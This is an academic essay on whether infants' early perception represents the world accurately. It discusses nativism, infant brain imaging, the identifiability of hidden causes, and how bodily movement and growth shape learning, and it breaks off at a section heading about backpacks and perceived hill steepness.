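Inherited structure is a more serious obstacle to the argument than belief. *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity* (Laurence and Margolis, 2015) argues that research on plasticity, which many people take to refute nativism, supports it. The paper treats the dispute as one about which kinds of systems people learn with, not whether they learn. Empiricists hold that a few general-purpose systems do nearly all the learning. Nativists add many special-purpose systems, perhaps for faces, food, number or other minds, that restrict what an animal can learn and make some things much easier to learn than others.

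They argue that the brain changes only within limits, and that innate specialisation best explains those limits. In one experiment, mice had a mutation that stopped their neurons from releasing any neurotransmitter, so no signal could cross a synapse. At birth their brains looked almost identical to those of their normal littermates, including the layers of the cortex and the main pathways. The mice then died, so we cannot know how their brains would have developed. Even so, the result means the first premise applies only to the fine adjustment of a brain whose overall plan does not depend on input.

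Laurence and Margolis rely most on studies of people who have been blind since birth or early childhood. When these people judge where a sound comes from, they use a part of the visual cortex that sighted people use to judge where a visible object is. A region that responds to the direction of visible movement in sighted people responds to the direction of moving sounds in blind people. In another study, blind and sighted participants heard the names of animals and artefacts and judged the size of the things named. The two kinds of word activated different parts of the visual cortex, in the same arrangement in both groups. Laurence and Margolis conclude that these areas have innate functions and will use suitable information from any sense. They interpret the experiments on rewired ferrets much as Makin and Krakauer do.

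An empiricist can answer that blind people live among the same things as everyone else. Objects still have locations, and blind people learn about animals through touch, hearing and conversation. If vision and hearing lead to the same categories, that might be because the world contains them, an explanation an optimist would welcome. But this explains what blind people learn, not where in the brain they learn it. If the same small area develops the same function in people with such different experience, something inherited must guide its development, even if only a pattern of long-distance connections.

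The case of a patient called Adam is harder for empiricists to explain. He suffered brain damage when he was one day old. At 16 his knowledge of artefacts was normal or nearly so, but he could not recognise faces, and he did no better than guessing on questions about living things, whether about their appearance or other facts. His healthy brain tissue had had 16 years to learn about animals and people. If cortex were a general-purpose learner, it is hard to see why it would have failed at only these tasks. A single patient is weak support for a general theory, but his case does suggest that input and spare tissue are sometimes not enough for learning.

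Inherited structure does not make early perception inaccurate, since that structure may suit the world. Psychologists disagree about whether it is part of perception. Spelke (2023) argues that six systems of "core knowledge" appear early in infancy and guide later learning, and she places them between perception and explicit belief. Bai, Hafri and colleagues (2025), in *Core Perception*, argue that many of these systems are part of perception. They point out that adult vision also represents objects as solid, cohesive and persisting through time, and does so quickly, automatically and regardless of what the viewer believes.

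If Bai and colleagues are right, a baby who looks longer when one object seems to pass through another might just see the objects as solid, without having reasoned about solidity. The third premise would then be right that concepts do not filter the baby's input, but the perceptual system would still contain an assumption of solidity. This assumption makes perception more reliable because most of the objects that babies meet are solid.

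### Visual categories at two months

Brain scans of very young infants might show what is in place before experience and language have had much time to work. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (2026), O'Doherty, Dineen, Cusack and colleagues showed pictures to awake infants inside a scanner. They obtained usable data from 101 two-month-olds, 44 nine-month-olds and 17 adults. The 36 pictures came from 12 categories, such as cats, trees and shopping carts. For every pair of pictures, the researchers measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were, which gave them a table of similarities for each age group that they could compare across ages.

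In the part of the visual cortex that adults use to recognise objects, the two-month-olds' table already resembled the adults', with a correlation of 0.58, which rose to 0.65 at nine months. The tables also matched a simple division between animate and inanimate things more closely with age. After allowing for size, colour, elongation and compactness, that correlation rose from 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age* reports the view of Heather Kosakowski, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, that adults' visual representations are more like infants' than researchers had thought.

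These categories appear before infants know words, which supports the third premise, but it is less clear that they support the first. O'Doherty and colleagues compared the infants' brain responses with those of an artificial network before and after it had trained on images, and the trained network matched them better. A version trained without labels gave similar results, so the infants' brains responded to features that a learner could extract from images alone. But evolution could also have built such features in, and the researchers leave open whether two months of blurry vision was enough to learn them. At two months, an area at the side of the visual cortex that handles an intermediate stage of processing in adults showed no reliable response to the differences between pictures. Categories therefore do not seem to develop one stage at a time from the eye inward, although one might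 expect them to if the input alone were building them.

The study compares infants' responses with those of adults and networks, not with the things in the pictures, so it does not test accuracy. The researchers chose the pictures partly because they produced strong and clearly different responses in adults, which favours distinctions that adults already make. Infants' and adults' brains both grouped rubber ducks, one of the 12 categories, with the animals, and O’Doherty and colleagues counted them as animate in the part of the analysis that mapped the groups. These areas probably track whether something looks like an animal, which is usually a good guide to whether it is one, though not for rubber ducks.

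### What watching cannot settle

According to the fourth premise, if a learner with no goals, concepts or language receives perfectly regular input, its representations should come to mirror the causes of that input. This is possible in principle only if the causes are identifiable, meaning that the data could rule out every rival account of what caused them.

Imagine a learner that comes across one stone a day, lying in the sun. It receives two signals, how bright the stone looks and how cool it feels. The hidden causes are the strength of the sunlight, z₁, and the paleness of the stone, z₂. Strong sunlight makes a stone brighter and less cool. A pale stone reflects more light and absorbs less, so it is both brighter and cooler. If we measure everything from its average and choose suitable units,

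brightness: x₁ = z₁ + z₂

coolness: x₂ = z₂ − z₁.

Let z₁ and z₂ be independent, each with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and variance 1. Brightness and coolness then both have variance 2. Their covariance is 1 − 1 = 0, and because they are jointly Gaussian, this makes them independent. So the learner finds that a stone's brightness gives no information about its coolness.

It could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Perhaps each stone has a shining power, u₁, that affects only its brightness, and a separate cooling power, u₂, that affects only its coolness:

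x₁ = √2 u₁ and x₂ = √2 u₂.

If the two powers are independent Gaussians with a variance of 1, this account predicts the same combinations of signals, with the same frequencies, as the true account. Examining a million more stones would therefore give the learner no reason to prefer the true one.

The same thing happens with any number of causes. Write the signals as x = Az, where the matrix A describes how the causes mix. Let R be any rotation, so that RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix. The rotated causes Rz are also independent Gaussians with a variance of 1. And since

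x = Az = (ARᵀ)(Rz),

a learner that believes in the rotated causes, and in the mixing matrix ARᵀ, fits the data just as well. All that the data can reveal is the covariance of the signals, which is AAᵀ on both accounts. The shining and cooling powers are what we get by rotating sunlight and paleness through 45 degrees. A cloud of Gaussian points with equal variance in every direction is round, so it looks the same however we turn it, just as a square looks the same after a quarter turn. This is the same problem of symmetry that Churchland's method of fitting maps has. His test by prediction does not help either, because both accounts of the stones produce the same expectations.

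How much this matters depends on the standard of accuracy. Rotation does not change distances, so two stones that are alike in sunlight and paleness are just as alike in shining and cooling power. The rotated representation meets Edelman's standard perfectly and carries all the information about the causes, but it is wrong about what the causes are. This error matters when conditions change. If a cloud covers the sun, every stone becomes dimmer and cooler at once. Someone who knows about sunlight can explain this with a single change, but someone who believes in the two powers has to suppose that both happened to change together in every stone.

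Rotation is the mildest form of the problem because it applies when causes combine by simple addition. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved that if causes can combine in any way, there are always infinitely many sets of independent factors that would explain the same data. In one of their constructions, the first factor is the first signal, and the second factor is the second signal's rank among all the cases with the same value of the first. Any given rank is equally common whatever the first signal's value, so the two factors are independent. This works on almost any continuous data, so finding independent factors is no evidence of having found the causes. These factors need not preserve distances either, so the optimist cannot always appeal to structural correspondence instead.

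Francesco Locatello and colleagues extended the result in 2019 to methods that try to separate the causes of images, such as an object's shape, colour and position. They proved that, without further assumptions, a learner can always replace the independent causes with a different set, each mixing all the originals, that produces the same data. They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the training settings often affected the outcome more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

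The fourth premise is false as it stands, but any of several added assumptions about the causes or how they combine would make it true. Suppose that the causes add, as with the stones, but do not have Gaussian distributions. The sunlight is either strong (z₁ = 1) or weak (z₁ = −1), and each stone is either pale or dark, with the same two values. Whenever a stone's brightness is 2 or −2, its coolness is 0, and whenever its brightness is 0, its coolness is 2 or −2. The signals are still uncorrelated, but each gives information about the other, so the account with two separate powers fails. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that a learner can identify independent causes that add together, apart from their order and scale, as long as no more than one is Gaussian.

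Changes over time can also help the learner choose between the two accounts. Suppose that it now looks at one stone after another. Sunlight changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one look and the next, but the paleness of neighbouring stones has a correlation of only 0.1. One stone's shining power will then have a correlation of (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4 with the next stone's cooling power, which should not happen if the two powers are unrelated. Sunlight and paleness do not predict each other, so the learner can tell that they are the better account, even though both are Gaussian. If sunlight and paleness changed at the same rate, the correlation between the powers would be zero and the ambiguity would return.

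Recovering causes that combine in more complicated ways requires stronger assumptions. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that two causes can be recovered up to a rotation if the mixing preserves angles and meets some further conditions. Later work by Hyvärinen and others uses an additional signal, such as the time of day or input from another sense. It assumes that the causes are independent once this signal is known and that they vary with it in sufficiently different ways.

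An infant's input probably has several of these helpful features. Light and objects usually change at different rates, and many natural signals are far from Gaussian. But these features help only if the learning rule can use them. Oja's rule responds only to which signals vary together at a given moment, so in the stones example it would miss both the unusual distributions and the timing. A brain that does better must have a rule that uses them, and it presumably inherits that rule. This creates a conflict within the optimist's argument. The input alone does not single out its causes, so the less the brain adds to it, the weaker the case for the fourth premise. Early perception can still be reliable, but only if what the brain adds is suited to the world. The learner in the stones example could also pick up a stone and carry it into the shade.

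## How the body shapes what the developing brain learns

An infant's body affects what its brain learns in four ways. The body's form limits which signals can reach the brain, and posture and movement select among those signals. Movement also creates new signals. As the body grows, a calibration that was right at one age becomes wrong at a later one. Any of these effects could make the brain's representations more or less accurate.

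### The signals a body can receive

No learning rule can teach an animal to distinguish two states of the world that affect its senses identically. Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, describes electric fish, which produce a field around their bodies and use it to sense nearby things that conduct electricity. A person swimming beside the fish gets no such signal, and so does not know which nearby objects conduct, but is not mistaken about them either.

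The limits of a body can also provide information. An owl whose ears were in the same place would hear every sound in both ears at once, and would lose its main cue to horizontal direction. Lickliter (2021), in *Advancing Embodiment Research From a Developmental Point of View*, argues that bodily constraints make some outcomes possible while ruling out others. An infant's poor eyesight may be another example. Sirois, Spratling and colleagues (2007), in *Précis of Neuroconstructivism*, point out that a baby sees objects within its reach most clearly, which could help it connect how a thing looks with how it feels.

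Animals that have similar visual signals available may still rely on different ones. When an animal moves, nearby surfaces slide across its view faster than distant ones, so the motion changes abruptly at an object's edge. Pak reports that humans, macaques and lemurs use these changes to separate objects from their background, while tree shrews and rats rely on texture.

### What posture and movement bring into view

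A young infant's view depends mainly on its posture and on other people. Researchers have recorded these views by fitting cameras to infants' heads. In 2014 Kari Kretch, John Franchak and Karen Adolph had thirty 13-month-olds crawl or walk along a straight path. The crawlers saw more floor and less wall than the walkers, who looked straight ahead at their caregivers. Crawlers looked down and had to crane their necks or sit up to see the rest of the room. All the infants were the same age, so age does not explain the difference.

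What infants see also changes over the first two years. Caitlin Fausey, Swapnaa Jayaraman and Linda Smith collected 143 hours of everyday recordings from 34 infants between one month and two years old. In their 2016 report, faces were common in the early months, and hands, usually touching objects, became common later. In 2011 Smith, Chen Yu and Alfredo Pereira compared the views of toddlers and parents as they played with toys together. The parent could usually see all the toys, but the toddler often saw only one, so close that it hid the others. Short arms are probably part of the reason. A toy 10 cm wide spans about 28 degrees at 20 cm from the eyes and covers about six times as much of the view as it would at 50 cm.

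These views all come from real things, but they are not a fair sample of the world. An infant that took its first months as typical would expect faces to be much more common than they are, and would too readily mistake a vague face-like pattern for a face. The toddler's view is just as selective, but it probably helps with learning, because a toy that fills the view and turns in the hand is easy to tell apart from everything else.

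Moving around also seems to improve infants' search for hidden objects. Smith and Gasser (2005), in *The Development of Embodied Cognition*, describe a task in which an infant repeatedly finds a toy that an experimenter hides in one place. The experimenter then hides it somewhere else while the infant watches. A few seconds later, infants of 8 to 10 months usually reach for the old place, but those over 12 months search correctly. Individual infants stop making the mistake when they begin to move about by themselves. When experimenters used baby walkers to get infants moving three or four months earlier than usual, the infants also began to search correctly sooner, so age alone cannot explain the improvement. Smith and Gasser think that moving over, into and around things gives infants new evidence about how objects, places and their own bodies are related.

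### Input that the infant causes itself

Movement makes the input harder to interpret as well as richer. If we measure angles from the direction of gaze,

shift of the image = movement of the object − movement of the eye.

When someone turns their eyes 10 degrees to the right, the image of a still lamp shifts 10 degrees to the left. If the eyes stay still and the lamp swings 10 degrees to the left, its image shifts in the same way. In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that the nervous system tells the two cases apart using a copy of its command to the muscles. It predicts from the copy how the image will shift, and attributes any remaining shift to the world. They used the term "reafference" for sensory input caused by an animal's own movement, and "exafference" for input with an outside cause.

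The prediction is useful only if the brain knows how large a shift each command produces. An infant could learn this by moving often. Lamps and people mostly move for reasons unrelated to the infant's commands, so their effects average out over many movements, leaving the shift that the infant causes. An infant carried by someone else has no command to compare with the shift.

Richard Held and Alan Hein tested how much self-produced movement matters in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark and, for three hours a day, put them in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten could walk around, pulling its partner along in a small carriage, so both saw much the same changing scene. Held and Hein then tested ten pairs on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just below one side and far below the other. All ten walkers stepped down on the shallow side every time, while the passengers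 chose a side more or less at random. After two days of moving freely in the light, the passengers behaved normally.

The passengers' behavior cannot be fully explained by a general reluctance, brought on by riding in the carriage, to respond to what they saw. In a later experiment described in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, each kitten had one eye open while it walked and the other open while it rode. The kitten later avoided the deep side when it used the eye that had been open during walking, but not when it used the other eye.

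Attention is a better rival explanation. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues repeated the carousel experiment but gave some of the kittens that could not walk something interesting to watch, toy cars racing on a track. These kittens learned to avoid the deep side. So did others that could operate a go-cart by lifting their heads, which shows that walking is not necessary. But the kittens could move their heads, which also produces reafference, so Walk's result does not show that a completely passive animal would learn.

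The visual cliff also measures what a kitten does, so a kitten that was carried passively might see the drop without having learned to guide its feet by it. Kittens that have never seen their own paws stretch out their legs as a surface approaches but cannot aim them. In another experiment, kittens had only one eye open at a time and could aim a paw only with the eye that had seen it. These kittens lacked a link between sight and a particular limb, but they may have seen the surface quite well.

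Held found similar effects in adults wearing prisms. They adapted if they walked around, but not if they sat in a wheelchair, whether someone pushed them or they moved it themselves. Other researchers found that people could adapt after passive movement, or after no movement at all. By the late 1970s most researchers had concluded that self-produced movement helps people adapt but is not essential. *Rediscovering Richard Held* argues that the dispute was partly about words, because a person can start a movement, control it or merely monitor it, and someone described as "passive" in an experiment may still be doing some of these.

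*Effects of Matched and Mismatched Visual Flow and Gait Speeds* reviews more recent experiments and reports that when mice grow up with visual motion unrelated to their running, signals about running and vision do not interact normally in the visual cortex. According to the same review, infants who have crawled for at least three weeks have brain responses to visual motion like those of older children and adults, while infants who have not yet crawled do not.

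Many neuroscientists think that some cells in the mouse visual cortex compare the motion the animal sees with the motion its running should produce, and fire when the two differ. *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* reports that removing these receptors leaves cells in the cortex responding like those of mice raised without the normal link between running and what they see. *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex* offers a simpler explanation. About 13 per cent of the cells in that experiment met the usual criteria for detecting a mismatch, but their responses depended on which angles and speeds they preferred, and running only made the responses stronger. If so, these cells do not show that the cortex predicts what the mouse will see as it runs, although the effect of a mouse's upbringing would still need an explanation.

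### Twitches and the late arrival of cortical control

Infants produce a great deal of reafference long before they can walk, much of it while asleep. Human newborns sleep up to 16 hours a day. About half of this is REM sleep, and *Do twitching and twitch-spindle coupling differ between N2 and N3 sleep* notes that they twitch all over during it. *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition* (Blumberg and Adolph, 2023) estimates that an eight-day-old rat twitches hundreds of thousands of times a day. *Sleep as a driver of pre- and postnatal brain development* traces a rat's limb twitches to the red nucleus, a midbrain region that sends commands down the spinal cord. Feedback from the limb then travels up to the brain.

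Twitches may be particularly good for learning about the body because they often involve a single muscle. If an infant always bends its hip and knee together when it kicks, the feedback from kicking cannot show which muscle moves which joint, but the feedback from a twitch of one muscle can. Reid, Sattler and Dooley (2026), in *Motor cortex activity during sleep and wake movements sharpens across development*, found that in 12-day-old rats, cells in the forelimb area of the motor cortex responded to twitches of the forelimb but not to those of the hindlimb, whiskers or tail. The cortex already distinguished these parts of the body by that age, but the experiment did not test whether it had learned to do so from twitches.

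The cortex's early responses can also lose information about how strong a stimulus is. *More Than a Small Brain* explains that sensory areas in infant rodents tend to respond with all-or-none bursts, so a weak stimulus and a strong one can have the same effect. The bursts do amplify the input and probably strengthen its connections to the cortex.

In *A transient feature of the inferior olive supports the development of cerebellar internal models*, Richardson, Sokoloff and Blumberg (2025) tested whether young rats need signals about their own twitches. The inferior olive, in the brainstem, sends signals to the cerebellum, which learns to predict the sensations that a movement will cause. At 12 days, 59 per cent of the cells they recorded in the olive responded to twitches, and 35 per cent responded when the experimenters stimulated a limb to make it move. At 20 days the figures were 40 and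 65 per cent. The young cells responded within 50 milliseconds of a twitch, which suggests that they were receiving copies of the motor command. The results show a weaker response to outside stimulation at 12 days, although the preprint's abstract reports no response.

Richardson and colleagues then destroyed the fibres from the olive to the cerebellum when rats were either 12 or 19 days old, and looked for signs of prediction at 20 days. Only the early damage severely disrupted it. They conclude that the cerebellum needs the copies while it is learning to predict. But the rats with early damage had also gone eight days without the fibres rather than one, and the damage removed everything the fibres carry, not just the copies. The recordings are firmer evidence that part of the infant brain receives more about its own commands than about outside events. This does not fit well with the idea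 that early learning comes mainly from the world acting on the senses.

The motor cortex starts as a sensory area. In young rats, the brainstem produces a movement and cells in the motor cortex fire afterwards. Blumberg and Adolph report that in kittens less than 60 days old, electrical stimulation of the motor cortex caused movement at 5 per cent of sites, compared with about 67 per cent by 81 to 90 days. Even in 24-day-old rats, Reid and colleagues found that 45 per cent of the red nucleus's twitch-related activity came before the twitch began, compared with 29 per cent in the motor cortex.

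Blumberg and Adolph estimate that the human cortex begins to control movement at three to six months. Researchers cannot put electrodes into healthy babies, so the estimate relies partly on a model of the order of brain development across species, which Cusack and colleagues also cite as evidence of the newborn brain's maturity. It also relies on evidence from babies who had a stroke around birth. A similar stroke often paralyzes an adult immediately, but these babies typically show no disability until at least six months.

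Psychologists infer what infants know from how they move. In one experiment, newborns heard syllables repeated either 4 or 12 times and then looked longer at a picture with the matching number of objects. Researchers have linked this ability to an area of the cortex that processes number in adults. Blumberg and Adolph object that a newborn's cortex cannot yet direct its eyes. Either the brainstem does the matching, in which case the ability may not be an early form of the adult one, or the looking times do not measure a sense of number. They urge similar caution about claims that newborns have core knowledge or can imitate faces.

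Blumberg and Adolph's objection does not apply to all evidence about young infants. O'Doherty and colleagues found visual categories in two-month-olds by scanning the cortex, so their result does not depend on how the infants moved. But if Blumberg and Adolph are right, those categories could not yet have had much influence on the infants' behavior.

### When the body grows

Even a perfectly calibrated infant would soon need recalibration. Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh (2020), in *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces*, point out that as the arms, skull and eyes grow, the brain has to keep adjusting how it relates what it senses to how it moves. Depth perception with two eyes gives an idea of how large the errors could become without these adjustments.

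Each eye sees a scene from a slightly different position, and the brain uses the difference between the two images, called disparity, to judge depth. If one point is at a distance D and another is slightly farther away, by ΔD, their disparity in radians is approximately

δ = aΔD / D²,

where a is the distance between the eyes. Measurements that MacLachlan and Howland published in 2002 put this at a little over 40 mm in one-month-olds and about 60 mm in the late teens. The average for adults is about 63 mm.

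Suppose two points are 1 m away and 10 cm apart in depth. With eyes 40 mm apart, the disparity is 0.04 × 0.1 / 1² = 0.004 radians. With eyes 63 mm apart, it is 0.0063 radians. If the brain still assumed the infant spacing of 40 mm, it would interpret this larger disparity as a depth of 0.0063 / 0.04, or about 16 cm. A ball 10 cm across would look 10 cm wide and about 16 cm deep.

This assumes that the brain knows the ball is 1 m away. It might instead judge distance by how far the eyes turn inward toward the ball, which also depends on the distance between the eyes. With the infant setting, the ball would then seem to be only about 63 cm away. Its depth would come out as 0.0063 × 0.63² / 0.04, or about 6 cm, and its width would shrink in the same proportion. The ball would look round but too small and too near. The same outdated setting can therefore exaggerate or understate depth, depending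 on what other information the brain uses.

Both errors preserve the order of things in depth, so they would do little harm by Edelman's standard of matching similarities. They would still make a child miss when reaching for a ball, and the brain can use such misses to correct them. Because the eyes and the arm have both grown, a single miss does not show which one's setting is wrong, but a child who missed only with both eyes open would have evidence against the setting for the eyes. The corrections can be small, since the eyes move apart by an average of only about a tenth of a millimetre a month from infancy to the late teens. But the brain must be able to keep making these corrections for years, long after closing one eye has stopped having much effect on its wiring.

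### What acting can settle

Acting can also resolve some ambiguities that a learner who only watches cannot, such as the two balls whose images are the same size. Suppose the smaller ball is 1 m away and the larger one 2 m away. If the viewer's head moves 2 cm sideways, the direction of the nearer ball changes by about 0.02 radians and that of the farther one by about 0.01. The viewer can work out both distances by assuming the balls stayed still and knowing how far the head moved. In 2003 Mark Wexler found that people interpreted the same ambiguous visual motion differently depending on whether they moved their own heads or an experimenter moved them, so the command to move seems to affect what people see.

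A learner that can handle the stones can learn more from them than the passive learner, which was left with two equally good accounts. A stone's brightness is x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and its coolness is x₂ = z₂ − z₁, where z₁ is sunlight and z₂ is paleness. If the learner carries a stone into the shade, so that z₁ falls by 1, brightness falls by 1 and coolness rises by 1. If it then swaps the stone for one that is paler by 1, brightness and coolness both rise by 1. Each act shows how one cause affects both signals, so the two acts together reveal the whole mixing matrix A.

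This works for any number of causes that add together. If an act changes only the cause zₖ, the signals change by

Δx = aₖΔzₖ,

where aₖ is the column of A that belongs to that cause. A learner who believes in a rotated set of causes would have to say that almost every act changed several of them at once, in fixed proportions. If it assumes that each act changes one cause, it can reject nearly all such accounts. It still cannot tell which cause to call the first, what units to use or which direction to count as positive, but these make no difference to what it can predict. The method works even if the causes are Gaussian.

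Everything depends on the assumption that each act changes only one cause. Suppose that the learner's hand warms the stone on the way to the shade, so that coolness rises by only 0.5. The learner will conclude that a unit of sunlight adds 1 to brightness but takes only 0.5 from coolness. When it later sees an average stone in strong sunlight, with brightness 1 and coolness −1, its equations will be

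s + p = 1

p − 0.5s = −1,

where s is its estimate of sunlight and p its estimate of paleness. The solution is s = 4/3 and p = −1/3, so it will believe that the sunlight is stronger than it is and the stone darker. Its own body has biased the experiment.

Researchers in machine learning have proved more general results about such changes, which they call interventions. In 2023 Chandler Squires and colleagues assumed that the causes have linear effects on one another and on the signals they produce. They proved that one intervention on each cause is then enough to identify them all. If there is even one cause the learner cannot intervene on, different accounts may fit all its data.

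Other proofs allow more complicated mixing. In 2022 Johann Brehmer and colleagues showed that a learner can identify the causes behind a scene, apart from their labels and scales, if it sees the scene just before and just after an intervention, even without being told which cause changed. The proof assumes that the signals preserve all the information about the causes, that each intervention acts directly on one cause and overrides whatever normally determines it, and that any cause may be the one to change. In 2023 Phillip Lippe and colleagues showed that an agent may not even need to know what its actions affect. Their result assumes that each cause behaves one way when the agent acts on it and another way when the agent does not, and that the agent does not always act on the same causes together.

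Infants meet these conditions only in part. Turning the head changes the viewpoint and little else, and a twitch may move a single muscle. But shaking a rattle changes its position, appearance and sound at once. Babies also can't affect much of the world, such as the weather, so there they have to rely on the patterns they can observe and the assumptions they inherit.

### Partial representations

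Neuroconstructivism, a theory of development, makes these bodily effects central. Sirois and colleagues hold that representations always develop in a context that includes neighbouring cells, other brain areas, the body and other people. As brain areas compete and cooperate, each becomes more specialised. This produces partial representations spread across the brain, each containing just enough information for certain kinds of behaviour. In their view, representations "serve to cause behaviors rather than to mirror the environment".

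A simple robot called Didabot illustrates how little an agent may need to represent. It turns away from obstacles to its left or right but has a blind spot in front. When several of these robots were left among small cubes, they pushed the cubes into heaps. The robots seemed to be tidying up, although nothing in them represented a heap.

Learning to walk is a human example of learning that depends on context. *Rediscovering Richard Held* describes Karen Adolph's finding that infants who have learned to avoid dangerous stairs when crawling do not automatically avoid them when they start to walk. They may lack a general representation of how steep the stairs are, which we might expect to help them in either posture. Or they may see the steepness accurately but not know what they can manage when walking, since their balance is different.

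A partial representation can be fully accurate about the part it covers, just as a map of footpaths can be accurate without showing the geology. A representation that causes behaviour can also match the world, since reaching for a ball succeeds only if the brain has the ball's position roughly right. The categories in two-month-olds' visual cortex are also a problem for the claim that representations serve to cause behaviour, because they seem to exist before the cortex has much control over movement. A neuroconstructivist could answer that the categories exist to support later behaviour, but the infant does not yet know what that behaviour will be.

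Smith and Gasser describe a case in which bodily experience seems first to mislead infants and then to correct them. Babies can easily see most of the surfaces they touch. At nine months, they find it harder to get a toy out of a transparent box with an opening on one side than out of an opaque one, because they try to reach straight through the solid wall. Titzer, Thelen and Smith gave eight-month-olds either transparent or opaque buckets to play with at home, and gave their parents no instructions. A month later, the infants who had played with opaque buckets still failed with the transparent box, but those who had played with transparent ones quickly found the opening, having learned by touch to see a surface they had previously missed.

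## The objection that a brain shaped by its body represents needs and actions, not the world

The infants who played with transparent buckets learned to see a wall because it kept stopping their hands. A pessimist can accept that they learned something true and still ask why they learned that and not something else. Whether the wall was glass or plastic made no difference to getting a toy out, so the infants probably learned nothing about it. If an infant's body decides in this way which facts are worth learning, the adult brain may represent little beyond what its body needs and can do. The argument goes roughly like this:

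1. An animal's body determines which signals reach its brain and what the animal can do about them.
2. A developing brain keeps the representations that help the animal meet its needs and act, and does without the rest.
3. What helps one animal may be useless to an animal with a different body.
4. The finished brain therefore represents the animal's needs and possible actions, and not the world.

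Like the optimist's argument, this one is a reconstruction, and its conclusion is much stronger than its premises. People can mean at least three things by the objection. Suppose a walker is looking at a hill. On the selection version, she sees the slope correctly but misses much else about the hill, because her body gives her no use for it. On the distortion version, her needs change what she sees, so the same slope looks steeper when she is tired. On the no-independent-world version, the hill has no steepness apart from some creature's dealings with it, so her perception has nothing to match. A pessimist cannot hold both the distortion and no-independent-world versions, because a hill can look steeper than it is only if it has a slope of its own.

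The selection version has the most support from biology. Windridge and Thill argue in *Representational fluidity in embodied (artificial) cognition* that an organism perceives only what matters to its survival and reproduction, given what it can do. A lobster's claws can open shells, and its eyes are good enough to guide the claws, because the two evolved together. They consider humans a partial exception because people can reorganise their perception during their lives in ways that go far beyond immediate biological needs.

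It is often more useful to perceive facts that do not depend on the body. Daoust (2017), in *Seeing Things As We Do*, points out that coal in direct sunlight reflects more light than chalk in shadow, yet the coal looks black and the chalk looks white. How light or dark a surface looks depends mostly on the proportion of light it reflects. That proportion stays the same when the sun goes in, and is a better guide to what the thing is than the total amount of light reflected. Premise 3 is therefore true of only some useful facts.

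Perception that leaves things out can still lead to mistakes. Suppose a goat slips only on wet rock but cannot tell wet rock from dry. Around its home, eight in ten steep ledges are wet, compared with two in ten gentle ones. The goat sees every slope correctly, but because it cannot see the wetness, it will learn that steep ledges are four times as slippery. If it moves to a dry mountain, it will avoid steep ledges that are safe.

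### The enactive and action-oriented views

The no-independent-world version is closest to enactivism, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). *Extending cognitive development into the body and the environment* (Kliesch, 2024) describes their view this way: cognition arises from an agent's efforts to sustain itself, and things have meaning for the agent through what its body lets it do. Varela and his colleagues deny both that perception is meant to recover a "pre-given world" and that the mind invents a world and projects it outward. Their main example is colour. Birds, bees and people have different kinds of colour vision, so there is no single set of colours that they all see. Flowers also evolved some of their colours because bees could see them, so the bees' vision helped produce the colours it detects.

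Andreas Engel and Michael Anderson start from the idea that cognition exists to guide action. Williams (2017), in *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars*, reports that Engel and colleagues call for a "pragmatic turn" away from theories centred on representation. They reject the view that a thinker is a detached observer who builds a model of the world and then uses it to plan. Anderson treats the brain as a control system that keeps whatever matters to the organism within limits. On his account, an animal's basic problem is to decide which experience to seek next, given its goal. For example, someone adjusting a shower turns the tap until the water feels right, without needing a number for its temperature.

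But the person in the shower still needs to know which way to turn the tap. Williams argues more generally that even if the brain's purpose is to cope with the world, it may have to copy much of the world to do so. The fact that brains are for action therefore rules out only a model of the world built for its own sake.

The enactive argument from colour has a different weakness. It starts with descriptions of eyes, flowers and light, which can explain why animals see differently only if they are true whichever animal is looking. An enactivist can answer that biologists have bodies too, so their description is one more perspective. That may be so, but the way many perspectives fit together needs explaining. If an owl hears a mouse 20 degrees to its left, a second owl on the same perch, facing the opposite way, should hear it 160 degrees to its right. Anyone who knows how the owls are sitting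 can calculate one direction from the other. The simplest explanation is that the mouse has a position, and each owl's body stands in some relation to it. No similar calculation turns the colours a person sees into those a bee sees, because the bee's eye responds to ultraviolet light and ours does not, so Varela and his colleagues could be right about colour but wrong about location.

### Models that serve the body

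Williams thinks that a brain that represents things from its own body's point of view can still represent the world. He relies on predictive processing, the theory that the brain models the causes of its sensory input. The brain uses this model to predict the input and passes on only the prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual input. It can reduce this error by revising the model or by acting to make the input match the prediction. In the ambitious version of the theory that Williams discusses, the brain does all this to keep the body in a state in which it can survive.

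Following the philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski, Williams gives four reasons for calling such a model a representation. Its structure resembles that of the causes in the environment. The animal's actions succeed because of that resemblance. The brain can use the model to anticipate input it has not yet received, as someone can use a map to plan a route before setting out. Finally, the brain can use prediction errors to detect when the model is wrong. The model is also relative to the organism, since it covers only what matters to regulating that body. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett calls this part of the world the animal's "affective niche" and thinks that modelling the rest would waste energy.

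Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues object that if the brain is a scientist, it is a "crooked and fraudulent" one. Body temperature may illustrate what they mean. Suppose the brain predicts 37 degrees and the body's sensors indicate 36. An honest scientist would revise the prediction, but the brain keeps predicting 37 and makes the body shiver until the prediction comes true.

Williams replies that scientific models are also selective and simplified, but they are still models. He adds that the relations between a body, its surroundings and its possible actions are objective facts. The temperature example partly supports him. The brain keeps a false figure for the body's current temperature, but this strategy works only if the brain is right about what shivering does. A lizard, which warms itself by basking, has to be right about which rocks are in the sun.

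His fourth reason is weaker. Prediction errors measure a mismatch between the model and its input, not between the model and the world. Until the learner moved a stone, they could not have corrected its explanation of the stones by shining and cooling powers. Williams also says we should judge a model's errors against the practical ends it serves. This is a good answer to people who deny that brains contain representations, but it does not answer a pessimist who accepts representations and suspects that they are skewed towards the animal's needs.

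### Whether a heavy backpack makes a hill look steeper

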